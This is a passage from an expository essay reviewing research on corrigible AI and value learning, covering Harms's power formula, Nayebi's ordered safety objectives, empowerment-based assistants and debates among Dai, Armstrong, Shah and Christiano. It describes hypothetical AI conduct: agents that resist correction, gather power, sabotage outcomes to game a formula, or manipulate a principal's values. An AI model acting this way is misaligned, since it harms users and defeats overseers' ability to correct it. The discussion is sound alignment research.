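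If the servants bring the dish she ordered 70 per cent of the time, and each of the others 15 per cent, her meals are worth 44.5 on average. If someone with random tastes did the ordering, her meals would be worth 13.3, the average of the three scores. Her power is the difference, about 31. If the servants never make a mistake, it rises to about 57. But if they read her face and always bring her favourite, whatever she orders, she eats pizza every night and has no power, because her orders no longer affect anything.

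The general formula averages over all the values that a person might have:

power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The circumstances, including how the AI behaves |
| Q | An assumed distribution, fixed in advance, of how likely each possible set of values is |
| v and v′ | Two sets of values drawn independently from Q, each of which gives every outcome a score |
| d | The outcome when a person whose real values are v′ acts as someone with values v would |
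| d′ | The outcome when a person whose real values are v′ acts on them |
| E | The average over all these draws |

E[v(d)] is high when the world responds to what people do, even if their real values differ from v and the AI can see that. E[v(d′)] is a baseline that measures how good things look by v when someone with unrelated values acts. Harms subtracted it so that a powerless person would score zero.

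This formula doesn't depend on what a particular principal wants. Q gives simple values more weight than complicated ones and ignores all evidence about her. Harms designed Q this way because, if it followed the real probabilities, the AI could raise its score by changing which values people were likely to have, for example by making their values more random.

Rewarding an AI only for increasing its principal's power gives it no reason to avoid brainwashing her. Harms therefore multiplied the gain in power by a measure of how close her values stay to what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He acknowledged that this was crude, since it would discourage the AI from even discussing the history of philosophy with her. The measure also depends on her real values, which the rest of the formula leaves out. When a reader complained that corrigibility was supposed to make understanding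 human values unnecessary, Harms agreed that under his formula the AI would need at least a rough understanding of them to avoid disturbing them. He still saw an advantage, because its designers wouldn't need to supply that understanding beforehand.

In November 2025 he reported a much worse fault, which is that the formula rewards an AI for ruining things. Because the formula subtracts the baseline, an outcome that is bad by almost any standard lowers the baseline and raises the score. People always act on their real values in the baseline, but almost never in E[v(d)], where v and v′ are separate draws. An AI that knows both what someone values and what she does can therefore tell the two situations apart. It scores best by serving her faithfully when her action doesn't match her values and making everything as bad as possible when it does.

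To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that the menu has only pizza and cake. Alice is equally likely to prefer either, her favourite is worth 100 to her and the other dish 0, and rotten food is worth −100. Honest servants bring whatever she orders, so E[v(d)] is 100, the baseline is 50, and her power is 50. Now suppose that the servants know her tastes, bring rotten food when she orders her favourite, and otherwise bring the dish she ordered. Her actual taste and the drawn taste d agree half the time, which gives −100, and differ half the time, which gives 100 because the food is valued according to d, so E[v(d)] is 0. In the baseline her order always matches her actual taste, so the food is always rotten and the baseline is −100. Her power is therefore 100, twice what it is with honest servants.

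Real people mostly order what they like, so they would get the rotten food. Harms concluded that a powerful AI following the formula would make itself impossible to correct and turn as much of the universe as it could into garbage. None of the researchers who read his essays seems to have noticed the fault, which he found while working on a toy problem.

His first repair was to drop the baseline and maximise E[v(d)] alone. The AI then gains nothing by ruining things, and it still gains by giving people a way to express clearly what they want. But this formula goes wrong when instructions are unclear. Suppose every possible Alice says "bring me something nice", and 70 per cent of the values in Q favour pizza. Under the original formula, the choice of dish made no difference because it changed both averages equally. Without the baseline, pizza scores highest, so the AI brings pizza. More generally,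 it does what would suit typical, simple values, since those have the most weight in Q. Harms feared that most values would favour an AI gathering power to serve them. An AI with vague instructions might then gather power, without accepting correction, until someone made the instructions clear.

In this version, Q replaces inference about Alice and uses less information. The formula no longer includes her actual wants, but it still requires an assumption about wants.

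Harms also sketched a version that compared her with another random set of values, but it still had the minus sign and was even more complicated. He discarded the formula but kept it as a warning, adding a note to the opening essay that the formula had "failed catastrophically". He still favours corrigibility as the only goal, though he is now less hopeful that near misses will be easy to correct or that testing will keep revealing flaws.

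Before Harms discovered the fault in the formula, he advised against training an AI on it and preferred carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour. Potham and Harms proposed experiments along these lines in 2025 but reported no results. The examples raise the same question about manipulation as the formula did. When a reader asked how to collect examples of not manipulating people, Harms suggested starting with uncontroversial cases from a few familiar tasks and training the AI to be passive everywhere else. This is a cautious start, but people would learn little from it about how the AI would behave in the unfamiliar cases where they most need help.

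### Five objectives in a fixed order

Harms had tried to capture corrigibility in one quantity. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved that no single reward function can satisfy all the conditions that Soares and colleagues laid down, across situations in which the agent can switch itself off, tamper with its own reward, or cause a catastrophe that the reward fails to penalise. Nayebi's agent has five objectives instead, in order of priority:

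1. Deference: it waits for a person's approval before it acts, and doesn't shut itself down on its own initiative.
2. Switch access: it does nothing that changes the chance that the off switch will work.
3. Truthfulness: every message it sends is true.
4. Caution: it avoids actions that would change how well a varied set of other goals could still be met, since a large change suggests that the action is hard to reverse.
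5. Usefulness: it does the task well.

Nayebi gives each objective a weight and sets the weights far enough apart that being more useful can never make up for being less deferential. The condition is α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅, where α₁ to α₅ are the weights and B is the largest reward the task can give. If an agent acts without approval, its deference score falls from +1 to −1, which lowers its total score by 2α₁. The most it could gain on truthfulness, caution and usefulness together is 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, which the condition guarantees is less than 2α₁.

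Nayebi proved that in a single round, the best strategy for such an agent is to wait for approval, leave the switch alone, tell the truth, avoid irreversible steps, and only then be as useful as it can. If the agent has learned the five scores only approximately, the chance of a violation grows at most in proportion to the errors. A similar but looser guarantee covers many rounds and any agents the original agent creates, provided they inherit the same objectives.

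Four of the five scores need no estimate of what people want, and Nayebi suggests ways to compute them for current language models. Designers would score deference by how likely the model is to stop when told to, switch access by calculating how its actions affect the switch, and truthfulness by checking its statements against reference material. For caution, they would measure how much an action changes the model's internal representation of what remains possible. They would also have to choose the set of other goals, but the proofs require only that it be varied.

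Usefulness does need such an estimate. Nayebi would get it by the standard method, training a model to predict which outputs people, or an AI standing in for them, will prefer. The scheme therefore still includes value learning, but in the part where its errors matter least. Under the proofs' assumptions, a poor estimate of usefulness can't lead the agent to lie or to disable the switch. It can lead the agent to propose worthless or harmful plans, which the person who approves plans would then have to catch.

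Nayebi is explicit about this dependence, and shows that a corrigible agent can leave people worse off on average. To rule that out, Nayebi assumes, among other things, that the overseer switches the agent off whenever the evidence suggests that stopping would be better than going on. This assumption doesn't hold for a woman who signs forty contracts a day without reading them.

Checking the agent also has limits. Nayebi proved that no program can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have altered, whether it will ever break the rules. A program can check a fixed number of steps in a reasonable time, which is useful for testing but doesn't show whether the agent will break the rules later.

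### Helping without guessing the goal

Some researchers try to replace even the usefulness score. An assistant can help someone by increasing her *empowerment*, which is how much her actions affect the future. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) compares such an assistant to a good parent, who enables a child to make choices that matter rather than dictating the best outcome.

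They measure empowerment by mutual information, the amount an observer learns about one thing by knowing another. A person has a lot of empowerment if an observer who knows what she does now learns a lot about how things will turn out. Suppose blocks surround her on every side. Whichever way she tries to walk, she ends up in the same spot, so the observer learns nothing from her choice. An assistant that moves a block out of her way increases her empowerment without needing to know where she is going.

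To estimate this quantity, Myers and colleagues train two predictors of future states, only one of which receives the person's current action. If that one predicts much better, the action matters. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two, which it learns to increase by trial and error. The calculation uses what the person actually does, not the most she could do if she acted perfectly.

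They first tested the method in a simple grid, where a simulated person walks to a goal and the assistant can move obstacles. With two obstacles, it did about as well as an earlier empowerment method, though it learned more slowly. With more obstacles, up to ten, it did much better than the earlier method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They then tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook trained to imitate recorded play. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

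| Kitchen | Method of Myers and colleagues | Inferring the cook's reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen. The next best was often an assistant that moved at random, and the one that inferred the cook's reward did worse than random in two of the three kitchens, so beating it is poor evidence that inferring goals can't work. Myers and colleagues also describe a more interesting behaviour in the coordination ring. The assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. It followed the cook's lead, whereas an assistant that aimed only to finish dishes might have gone to the fuller pot.

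Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, a person's average success can't fall below a level that rises with her empowerment. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over all the states the world could be in, that she could eventually reach any state, and that she chooses better actions more often than worse ones. Like Harms's Q, the even spread of goals is an assumption about what she wants, used in place of knowledge. It fits real people badly, since anyone is indifferent to most of the states they could bring about. The theorem supports empowerment as a default for a helper that knows nothing about someone, but it doesn't show that a helper never needs to know anything.

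*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help programmers. Such assistants often suggest a large block of code, which the programmer accepts and then has to repair because one part rests on a wrong assumption. An assistant could ask what the programmer intends, but frequent questions are a burden. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the routine parts and stops when the programmer has a real decision to make.

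Their training method uses only programs that people have already written. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the text that follows is. It then picks the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to produce exactly that stretch. Suppose the threshold is one quarter and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The product of the first three is about 0.5, and including the fourth lowers it to about 0.15, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer. The programmer has little influence on the result through text that is easy to predict, so she loses little by letting the assistant write it.

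In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and deleted 26 per cent fewer characters of the code they had accepted. It also made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. In a separate test on hard coding problems, a simulated programmer (itself a language model) had a success rate that was on average 192 per cent higher with this assistant's help than with a baseline trained in a more standard way on written code. The human study was small, but its results for preference, acceptance and deletion are unlikely to be due to chance.

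This is the best evidence that an assistant can be useful without working out what its user is trying to achieve. The method still relies on knowledge of people, because the language model that judges predictability has learned what programmers usually write. If many programmers make the same mistake, that mistake is predictable too, and the assistant would learn to write it for them. The method suits work that alternates between routine steps and decisions. It is less clear how it would help the woman who asks for a sound business, because hardly any of the next step is routine.

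People don't always want more options, either. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has far fewer choices about where to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the parents' empowerment would have a reason to hinder that decision. People also give up options when they marry, sign a lease or make a promise. To tell a wise commitment from a bad one, the assistant would need some idea of what the commitment is for.

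Increasing one person's influence can also reduce another's. The experiments had a single human, but Myers and colleagues note that the method could easily target one individual among several. If a second cook joined the first in the cramped room, an assistant that counted only the first cook's influence could increase it by keeping the second away from the stove. Even if the assistant counted both cooks' influence, somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each when both wanted the stove. Myers and colleagues warn practitioners to take care over whose empowerment they maximise. They add that reversing the sign of the objective would produce an "assistant" that reduces a person's influence, which someone could use against political opponents.

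## The case that ultimate values cannot be left out

Harms, Nayebi, and Myers and colleagues all tried to keep a person's goals out of the agent's calculations, but each had to make assumptions about possible goals instead. Two critics of the narrow approach would have expected this. Wei Dai, who questioned the strategy-stealing assumption, and Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 corrigibility paper with Soares, have argued that an agent can't infer what someone wants now without some understanding of what that person ultimately wants. They doubt that an agent that accepts correction can know as little about people as Christiano hoped, though neither objects to building such agents.

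### What resources are for

Christiano's agent gathers resources for people who have not yet settled their values. In a 2019 discussion with Shah, Dai said an agent could learn this goal in two ways. It could learn a list of things its user finds useful, with a number for how much each is worth to her in the circumstances it has seen. That would be fairly easy, but the list would go out of date when circumstances changed. Or the agent could learn what a resource is in general, recognise new ones, and work out how much of one to give up for another. Dai thought this would be very useful but wasn't sure it was realistic. It is hard to see how an agent could weigh resources against each other in a new situation without at least a rough idea of what they were for.

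The difficulty comes from instrumental goals. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* describes reality as an enormous web of causes and effects, in which the value of a means depends on later events. A train ticket to a friend's town, for example, becomes worthless if the friend has gone away. A list of what resources are worth therefore holds only for the futures people expected when they made the trade-offs.

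Suppose the agent has watched the woman run her business for ten years and knows what she will pay for office space, staff time and a day off. Then AI systems take over most office work, and the agent has to invest a million pounds of her savings in either farmland or computing hardware. To use invented numbers, if she ultimately wants a quiet life in the country with her family, each pound spent on land is worth 1 to her and each pound spent on hardware 0.2. If she most wants a cure for the disease that killed her father, land is worth 0.1 and hardware 1.

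An agent that thinks both lives equally likely values land at 0.55 and hardware at 0.6, so it narrowly prefers hardware and buys it. If she wanted the quiet life, she has lost four-fifths of what the money could have done for her. An agent that is 80 per cent sure of the quiet life values land at 0.82 and hardware at 0.36, and buys the land, which is the right choice if she does want that life. It would have made the same choice at 60 per cent, because land is the better bet above about 53 per cent. Splitting the money is safer, but gives up at least 0.4 per pound compared with the right choice.

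So Dai is right that the agent needs some idea of her ends, though in this case a very rough one is enough. If she could easily swap land for hardware at any time, the agent could also avoid the problem by buying whichever would be worth more later and letting her exchange it once she decided. The problem remains for things she can't buy back, such as her health, her reputation, the years she spends on the business, or a say in a decision that society makes only once. The agent could also ask her which life she wants. It would then be asking about her ultimate values, but it wouldn't have to infer them.

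Shah replied that he meant the general concept of a resource, and that he imagined AI systems learning narrow values about as well as people do. Dai answered that people are good at this because they already know roughly what other people ultimately want. He then suggested a version Shah might accept, in which the agent knows its user's terminal values as well as a good assistant knows the boss's, and uses them to interpret what the user wants without trying to maximise them.

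Shah largely agreed. He expected the AI to have learned that people don't want to die, that they would probably like conscious life to continue, and that they probably prefer happiness to suffering, but not to be able to turn this into a function to maximise. He described most of his hope as using narrow value learning to build a corrigible agent, though he felt this was slightly wrong in a way he couldn't identify. He said he had left these hopes out of his essays because they were so much fuzzier than the rest.

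Under this reply, Dai's premise holds, but it doesn't follow that the agent needs to know all of a person's values. The reply is persuasive for many decisions, since knowing that people don't want to die rules out many terrible plans. But that knowledge doesn't help the agent choose between farmland and hardware, which would require knowing something about this particular woman. Such choices will become more common as the world becomes less familiar.

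Dai raised a related worry about competition. A paperclip maker knows exactly what its resources are for, whereas people make many mistakes in pursuing what they want, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An agent that deferred to those mistakes would do much worse than one that understood the person's real goals and planned for them. Dai also suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" in two ways. The phrase meant modest aims like appointments when he argued that the approach was safe, and aims as broad as acquiring flexible influence when he argued that it could compete. Christiano answered that the agents with modest aims were only a step in training. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but the AI people finally use would then pursue the broad aim, so Dai's question about weighing resources applies to it in full.

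### Which side effects matter

Armstrong thought that even an agent that only had to avoid doing harm would need to know something about human values. His essay *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* begins with scientists who announce that they have built a "low-impact" AI, meaning one that changes the world very little. It has four possible outputs. Three turn on lights, one green, one red and one blue. The scientists can never remember whether the fourth starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light.

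Starting a war obviously has a large impact, and turning on a light has a small one. But a utility function could give an astronomically bad score to a yellow light in a particular room during a particular hour and be indifferent to everything else. By that function, the war has no impact and turning on a yellow light there at that time is a catastrophe. Armstrong agreed that this is a very stupid function, but designers who want an AI to have a low impact by every possible function must include it. If they leave it out, they are using their knowledge of what people care about.

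He found the same gap in less artificial proposals. Some researchers had tested low-impact agents by whether they avoided breaking vases and making irreversible changes. Strictly speaking, every change is irreversible, and an agent that walks across a room permanently disturbs the air currents. The researchers counted the vases and ignored the air because people care about vases. In a later essay, he imagined an AI that notices its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact were measured by how much matter moves, killing everyone to restore the balance would count as a trivial side effect.

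This objection applies to Nayebi's caution objective, because a goal about yellow lights would only add to the variety of other goals that the proofs require. The agent would be cautious about the right things only if somebody chose those goals sensibly.

Armstrong made the same claim about corrigible agents and about systems that only answer questions. All of them must distinguish safe from dangerous behaviour, and he thought no purely abstract definition could do this. Many researchers agreed but expected the missing information about human values to be easy to add later. After many failed attempts, Armstrong suspected that adding it was much harder than everything else. Yet he also argued that it is strictly easier than specifying all of human values. People disagree about religion and politics, but nearly all would tell a cleaning robot to be careful with vases and ignore draughts. One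 partial description can therefore serve people with very different ultimate values.

In the comments, Shah objected that Armstrong was worrying about every conceivable utility function, including those that no one would hold. An AI that had learned to describe the world in sensible terms, he argued, would probably never treat the yellow light as a catastrophe. Computer scientists often get decent results on problems that have been proven unsolvable in general. Shah asked whether Armstrong wanted a chance of failure below one in a billion, which he allowed might require a formal definition. For ordinary justified confidence, he thought informal reasoning would do. Armstrong replied that he was asking for the unreasonable functions to be ruled out. Both agreed that something must do this, but Armstrong wanted the designers to do it explicitly, while Shah expected it to come with the concepts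 that a capable AI learns anyway.

Armstrong argued that a powerful AI could be safe only if designers aimed at human values from the start. Shah replied that any superintelligent AI would contain some information about human values, but this didn't mean designers had to build in all of them. The AI could do whatever a well-motivated human assistant would do, he said. Armstrong asked what it should do if its actions would determine which of two new AI designs people adopted, when both would lead to unfamiliar situations. Shah said it should explain the two possibilities and let the person choose. If the person's answer depended on the order of the questions, the AI should ask how they would like it to put such questions. If that also failed, it could choose at random or take an average.

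Shah thought that cases where an AI fails because it doesn't know all of someone's values are unlikely, solvable by deferring, or unimportant. Dai offered several harder cases. In one, a friend sends the user a new moral argument relevant to a decision she is about to make, but a hostile AI may have already influenced the friend. Shah said the AI would warn her and then defer to her decision. Dai answered that unless the AI can tell honest philosophy from philosophy designed to persuade, careless people will fall for such messages and careful people will have to stop discussing philosophy with anyone.

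Shah hoped that AI systems would be able to tell the difference, or at least present good counterarguments. He also distinguished Dai's cases from the ones he had meant, in which the AI doesn't know what the person wants. For example, an AI might inject someone with heroin because she will then want more heroin, or guess that she would rather stay on Earth than explore space and take irreversible steps to keep her there. In Dai's cases, he thought, the AI knows which outcomes are bad but not how to avoid them. He considered these failures plausible and worth attention, though a lower priority. The distinction is clear for heroin but less so for the friend's message. The AI may know that she doesn't want to be fooled, but to judge whether this argument would fool her, it needs some view of which arguments ought to convince her.

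### Helping someone to make up their mind

An agent that gives advice faces this difficulty constantly. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, imagined a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is writing his will. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums while he decides how to divide his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to see all the photos, so the valet could favour one grandnephew by putting the most flattering pictures of him on top. A good valet would bring a fair selection, or ask what the billionaire wanted to judge by and choose relevant pictures, neither of which requires any knowledge of the billionaire's deepest values.

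In a more complicated version of Armstrong's story, the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. It isn't clear whether the valet should coax him or include evidence of flattery without asking. In another version, the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he remembers his prime wrongly. The valet could serve the man as he is, as he was, or as he believes he was.

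In the last version, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could stress administrative costs, evidence, or a touching story about an animal. Each emphasis would turn him into a different sort of donor, and all of them would be consistent with the vague ideas he started with.

Armstrong accepted that an AI could learn to avoid plainly manipulative methods such as lies, threats and emotional abuse. But he thought this would achieve little if the AI could convince anyone of anything in an hour's pleasant conversation. He concluded that a definition of corrigibility has to compare where the person ends up with where they should have ended up. The AI would then have to do nearly all the work of finding out what the person truly values. It might need to know only a range of acceptable outcomes, or where the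 answer lies, for example that the person should value whatever is in a certain unopened safe. Armstrong asked why, after all that work, the AI should not maximise those values directly. He still thought weaker forms of corrigibility would be useful as training wheels while people worked out the rest.

Christiano answered that what matters is what the AI is trying to do. If asked whether he wanted his AI to change his values without his knowing, he would say no, however enjoyable the conversation. He could also ask the AI what it was trying to achieve, and if it admitted that it wanted him to believe something, he would tell it to stop. To hide its purpose through a long series of follow-up questions, it would have to tell an elaborate set of lies. Christiano saw a clear line between an AI that did this and one that didn't. Shah similarly thought that a valet is manipulating his employer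 if he talks up administrative costs because they make charities easier for him to compare, but not if he does it because he has noticed that his employer is frugal. Even then, the valet would ideally describe the various ways of making the case and ask which one his employer would endorse.

In Dai's counterexample, an AI tells its user that, as far as it understands moral philosophy, she probably ought to value something she doesn't, and it offers to set out the main arguments on both sides. The AI's understanding is slightly biased towards certain kinds of argument, so although it answers her close questioning honestly, she becomes convinced of something false. Armstrong added that Christiano's test doesn't help in the charity case, where the AI has to determine preferences that the person doesn't yet have. He also thought it was easy to mislead people with true statements. For example,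 a scheming valet who was asked about his aims could truthfully reply that he was trying to help with the will.

Christiano granted that people could reach wrong moral conclusions with an AI's help, as they can without it. He wanted the AI to influence people's values only in the ways they want, so that they would be no worse off than if they had thought things over on their own. He also suspected that compulsory schooling, new kinds of jobs and weaker family ties had already changed people's values more than AI would, in ways people never endorsed. Dai still worried that many users have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, so the AI's own tendencies will mostly decide how they do.

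Christiano's test is good at catching a valet who schemes, but it is less help to a valet who has to teach his employer about charity. The valet must choose which topic to mention first, and an employer with no opinions about charity can't say which order he would approve of. If the valet had some idea of what his employer has cared about all his life, his choice would at least be less arbitrary.

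### What she would want if she thought about it

Christiano agreed that an agent has to extrapolate even when it serves only immediate aims, because by "preferences" he meant preferences-on-reflection. In 2019 Dai and another reader, Issa Rice, asked him what "short-term" still meant if it included so much thinking. Rice listed six ways a preference could be short or long. The table shows them with Christiano's answers.

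| What varies | Short | Long | Christiano's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The preference concerns the near future | It concerns the far future | Short |
| How the agent chooses | By how good the person would judge the next action to be | By open-ended pursuit of a goal | Short |
| Reflection | What the person wants now | What she would want after long thought | Long |
| Search | A limited search that misses interesting consequences | A search that finds them | Neither: this is about skill, not aims |
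| Object of the agent's concern | Whatever she wants, as such | The particular things she wants | Neither: a separate question |
| Grasp of the reasons | She can understand them herself | She can check them only with AI assistants | Neither |

AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, is a simpler example. Its long-term preference is to win the game. Its short-term preference is the move its neural network favors before any search, and its short-term preference-on-reflection is the move it chooses after an enormous search. Christiano added that a perfectly reflective short-term preference would rank each move by P(win | move), the true probability of winning after that move.

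Only the next move is at stake in this calculation, but nobody can do it without knowing that the player wants to win. A grandmother who hopes to lose narrowly to her grandson would rank the same moves quite differently. For a person's choices in general, the probability of winning becomes a sum over possible outcomes:

value(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o is an outcome, P(o | a) is the chance of o after a, and U(o) is how much the person would care about o after reflection. Chess programs get U from the rules of the game. But an agent that ranks the woman's options for Tuesday as she would after long thought has to estimate U, at least for the outcomes those options could affect.

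One participant asked why the time horizon should be short at all. People like the taste of sweets and avoid them only because of the later effects, so an agent that cared only about the near future would conclude, on reflection, that its user wanted junk food. Extending the horizon from ten minutes to a hundred years would only move the problem, because the agent would still ignore concerns about anything later. Christiano thought they had misunderstood each other. He meant preferences about what happens soon, and people usually judge what happens soon by its later consequences. A woman who cares about her health therefore prefers, in his sense, to skip the sweets tonight. He had in mind goals such as control, knowledge and resources, and rarely thought about things people want in the near future for their own sake.

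This answers the puzzle by including her long-term concerns in her short-term preferences. In familiar cases, the agent doesn't need to know what those concerns are. If she has turned down dessert a hundred times, it can predict that she will turn it down again. Now suppose a new drug makes sweets harmless but dulls the sense of taste after age sixty. The agent has no record of such choices, so it has to work out how much she would care about each effect.

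Rice's larger worry was that the whole purpose of reflection is to change people's minds, so the reflective user and the actual one will disagree about many things. An agent that sides with the reflective user is likely to leave the actual one unhappy. Worse, it could overrule her and claim that she would agree if she thought about it. Christiano replied that he meant a person's *actual preferences*, and that he would rather have an AI that satisfied his own actual preferences than any other kind. He regarded what someone would say after an ideal process of reflection as the best available guide to these preferences, but not as their definition, because any particular process could go wrong. For instance, his reflective self might turn out to be selfish and opposed to what he values now.

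Christiano also argued that if corrigibility is relatively easy to learn, the agent will either defer to its user, do something she would on reflection consider even better, or make a predictable mistake about what she wants. He hoped a clever enough agent would avoid such a mistake.

Dai thought this required more than an agent that had learned corrigibility. Such an agent might correctly learn that its user now wants it to defer to her, but then model her reflection badly and conclude that she would change her mind. It might also start from a wrong picture of what she currently thinks, or model the reflection of the wrong person. Christiano agreed that the agent still has to be trying to do the right thing, and said that getting this wrong seemed to be the main way his approach would fail. As Dai understood the standard, the agent takes an action if it could give an explanation that a hypothetical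 person would judge good, and the method of judging comes from a hypothetical deliberation. Only the starting point, how the user now wants to deliberate, comes from a real person.

If the agent must always obey a shutdown order from the real woman, as Christiano was willing to require, she can stop it when its picture of her reflective self is wrong. But this protects her only when she notices the error. When she sees no reason to intervene, the agent keeps acting on its guess about what she would want if she became that reflective self.

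### Aiming for the full set of values anyway

If immediate aims involve so much extrapolation, there is a case for targeting all of a person's values. Dai wanted an AI to be as competent in moral philosophy and value learning as in science and persuasion, and preferably more so, to leave a margin of safety. He didn't think this was too much to ask. Christiano agreed that an AI might be relatively worse at tasks where feedback is slow, including moral reasoning, but ranked this problem well below corrigibility.

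Armstrong has proposed a procedure for reaching the full target. According to the summary in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, it starts from partial preferences, which are simple judgements that one thing is better than another, along with the picture of the world the person had in mind when making them. Some of these are preferences about preferences, such as the wish to put one's long-term needs before one's short-term desires. The procedure sorts the preferences by level and combines them from the top down, revising its method after each level, so higher-level preferences help to settle conflicts among lower ones. The result is a utility function over entire histories of the world.

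Some researchers think that an agent whose only final goal is to realise human values would accept correction without any special training. If it knows that it doesn't fully know what those values are, it has a reason to ask people and listen to the answers. It would also be harder to misuse than an obedient agent. If somebody forced its principal to give bad orders, an agent that shared most of her values would refuse them.

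The usual reply is that an agent with nearly the right values would still resist anyone who wanted to fix the remaining errors, whereas people can tell a corrigible agent to accept the new values. The strength of this reply depends largely on how harmful small errors are. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* Dai asked whether ambitious value learning might tolerate them just as well as corrigibility does.

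### Whether there is one set of values to learn

Ambitious value learning also requires that a person's values fit into one utility function. Such a function gives each option a number, so one of any two options must be better unless they are exactly equal. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people's preferences often have gaps, where neither option is better and they aren't equal either. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. If the two were exactly equal, a gift of a hundred pounds towards the move would make emigrating the better option. For someone who is torn, the hundred pounds makes no difference, and no assignment of numbers to the options can represent that. They cite experiments that found such gaps in people's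 preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that people construct preferences from their reasons and values when they need to choose. A ranking of two films does not show whether someone chose one because it was funnier or because it was shorter, so an agent that learned only the ranking could not reliably predict which film they would prefer next week. Values also change over time, and not only because people learn something. People adapt to what is available to them, drift, or deliberately practise an art until they come to appreciate it. In such cases, their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones, so an agent cannot choose between them by working out what the person would want with full information. It could combine a person's wishes at thirty, fifty and seventy, but it would need to know how much weight to give each.

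These doubts are a bigger problem for ambitious value learning than for the narrow kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a learned reward function is often adequate for a limited task such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. It is harder to find an adequate reward function for an assistant that works with one person for years. Its designers could give it a separate reward function for each kind of task, but an assistant that tried to maximise the total would gain by getting its user to give it easier tasks. For example, the woman's agent might persuade her to want a tidy calendar instead of a sound business.

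Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that such an assistant should follow standards of good assistance that people have agreed on. It would not assume that it knew what someone wanted or try to optimise her life. It would admit that some choices have no best answer and help her make them in an informed way. It would also recognise that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and would let those values develop without manipulating her. This proposal rejects the ambitious goal of maximising a person's preferences, but the assistant still has to know a good deal about what she values. It must also be able to tell a legitimate change of values from an illegitimate one, and the researchers concede that it isn't obvious how to do that.

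In *Humans are not agents*, Armstrong showed that even simple help can run into a conflict of this kind. A man doesn't want to live past a hundred, but every year he will want to live until the next. Following that short-term preference every year would mean living forever, and he has no settled opinion about which preference should win. The person who manages his diary must arrange for him to meet one of two philosophers. One would persuade him to follow his long-term preferences and the other his short-term ones, and whichever he meets first will settle his view permanently. The person managing the diary wants to give him what he prefers, but the choice of philosopher determines what he will prefer.

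An agent that only books appointments could easily have to choose which philosopher he sees. Knowing all his present values wouldn't help, since they don't determine the choice. The agent could ask him which one he would rather see, but his answer might depend on how it described them. Shah's last resort, a random choice, would at least keep the agent's own leanings from affecting the result.

People who doubt that there is a final set of values can still want an agent to be corrigible, and perhaps have more reason to. If people keep revising their values even after a great deal of reflection, an agent that learned those values completely would find its knowledge out of date when the values changed, so it would have to remain open to correction indefinitely.

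Shah and Dai both think that an agent needs some knowledge of a person's ultimate values to work out what that person wants now, and Armstrong thinks that a corrigible agent needs only part of them. They disagree about whether that knowledge must eventually be complete, and about whether the agent should act on it directly or only use it to interpret what its principal is asking for. Armstrong thinks that the more powerful an AI is and the further ahead its decisions reach, the more of a person's values it has to get right.

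## What choices reveal about a person who makes mistakes

Even an agent that serves only its principal's immediate aims has to find out what they are, and much of its evidence will come from the principal's behaviour. But people often do things they regret, and any stretch of behaviour fits many different sets of goals, so the agent can get the aims wrong. How much that matters depends on what the agent has to use them for.

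### Ambiguity that does no harm

Suppose the woman takes the train to work on eight mornings in ten and the bus on the other two. Economists and machine-learning researchers often assume that people choose better options more often, according to a fixed formula. Under that assumption, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, her choices reveal only the difference in value between the two:

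log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that she chooses a in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the value she expects from a, including everything that follows from it. The logarithm of 0.8/0.2 is about 1.39, so the train is worth 1.39 more to her than the bus. But the train and the bus could be worth 1.39 and 0, or 101.39 and 100, and watching her choose on more mornings wouldn't show which. Economists showed in the 1990s that choices alone can't determine a person's rewards, her beliefs and the weight she gives to the future.

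An agent that only books her morning travel can ignore this. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions a learner cannot distinguish using different kinds of data. They point out that this ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, a reward function could add a bonus when she reaches the platform and take the same bonus back when the train leaves, without changing which journeys are best. For most kinds of data, a learner that only needs to find the best behaviour in the setting where it learned can use any reward function that fits.

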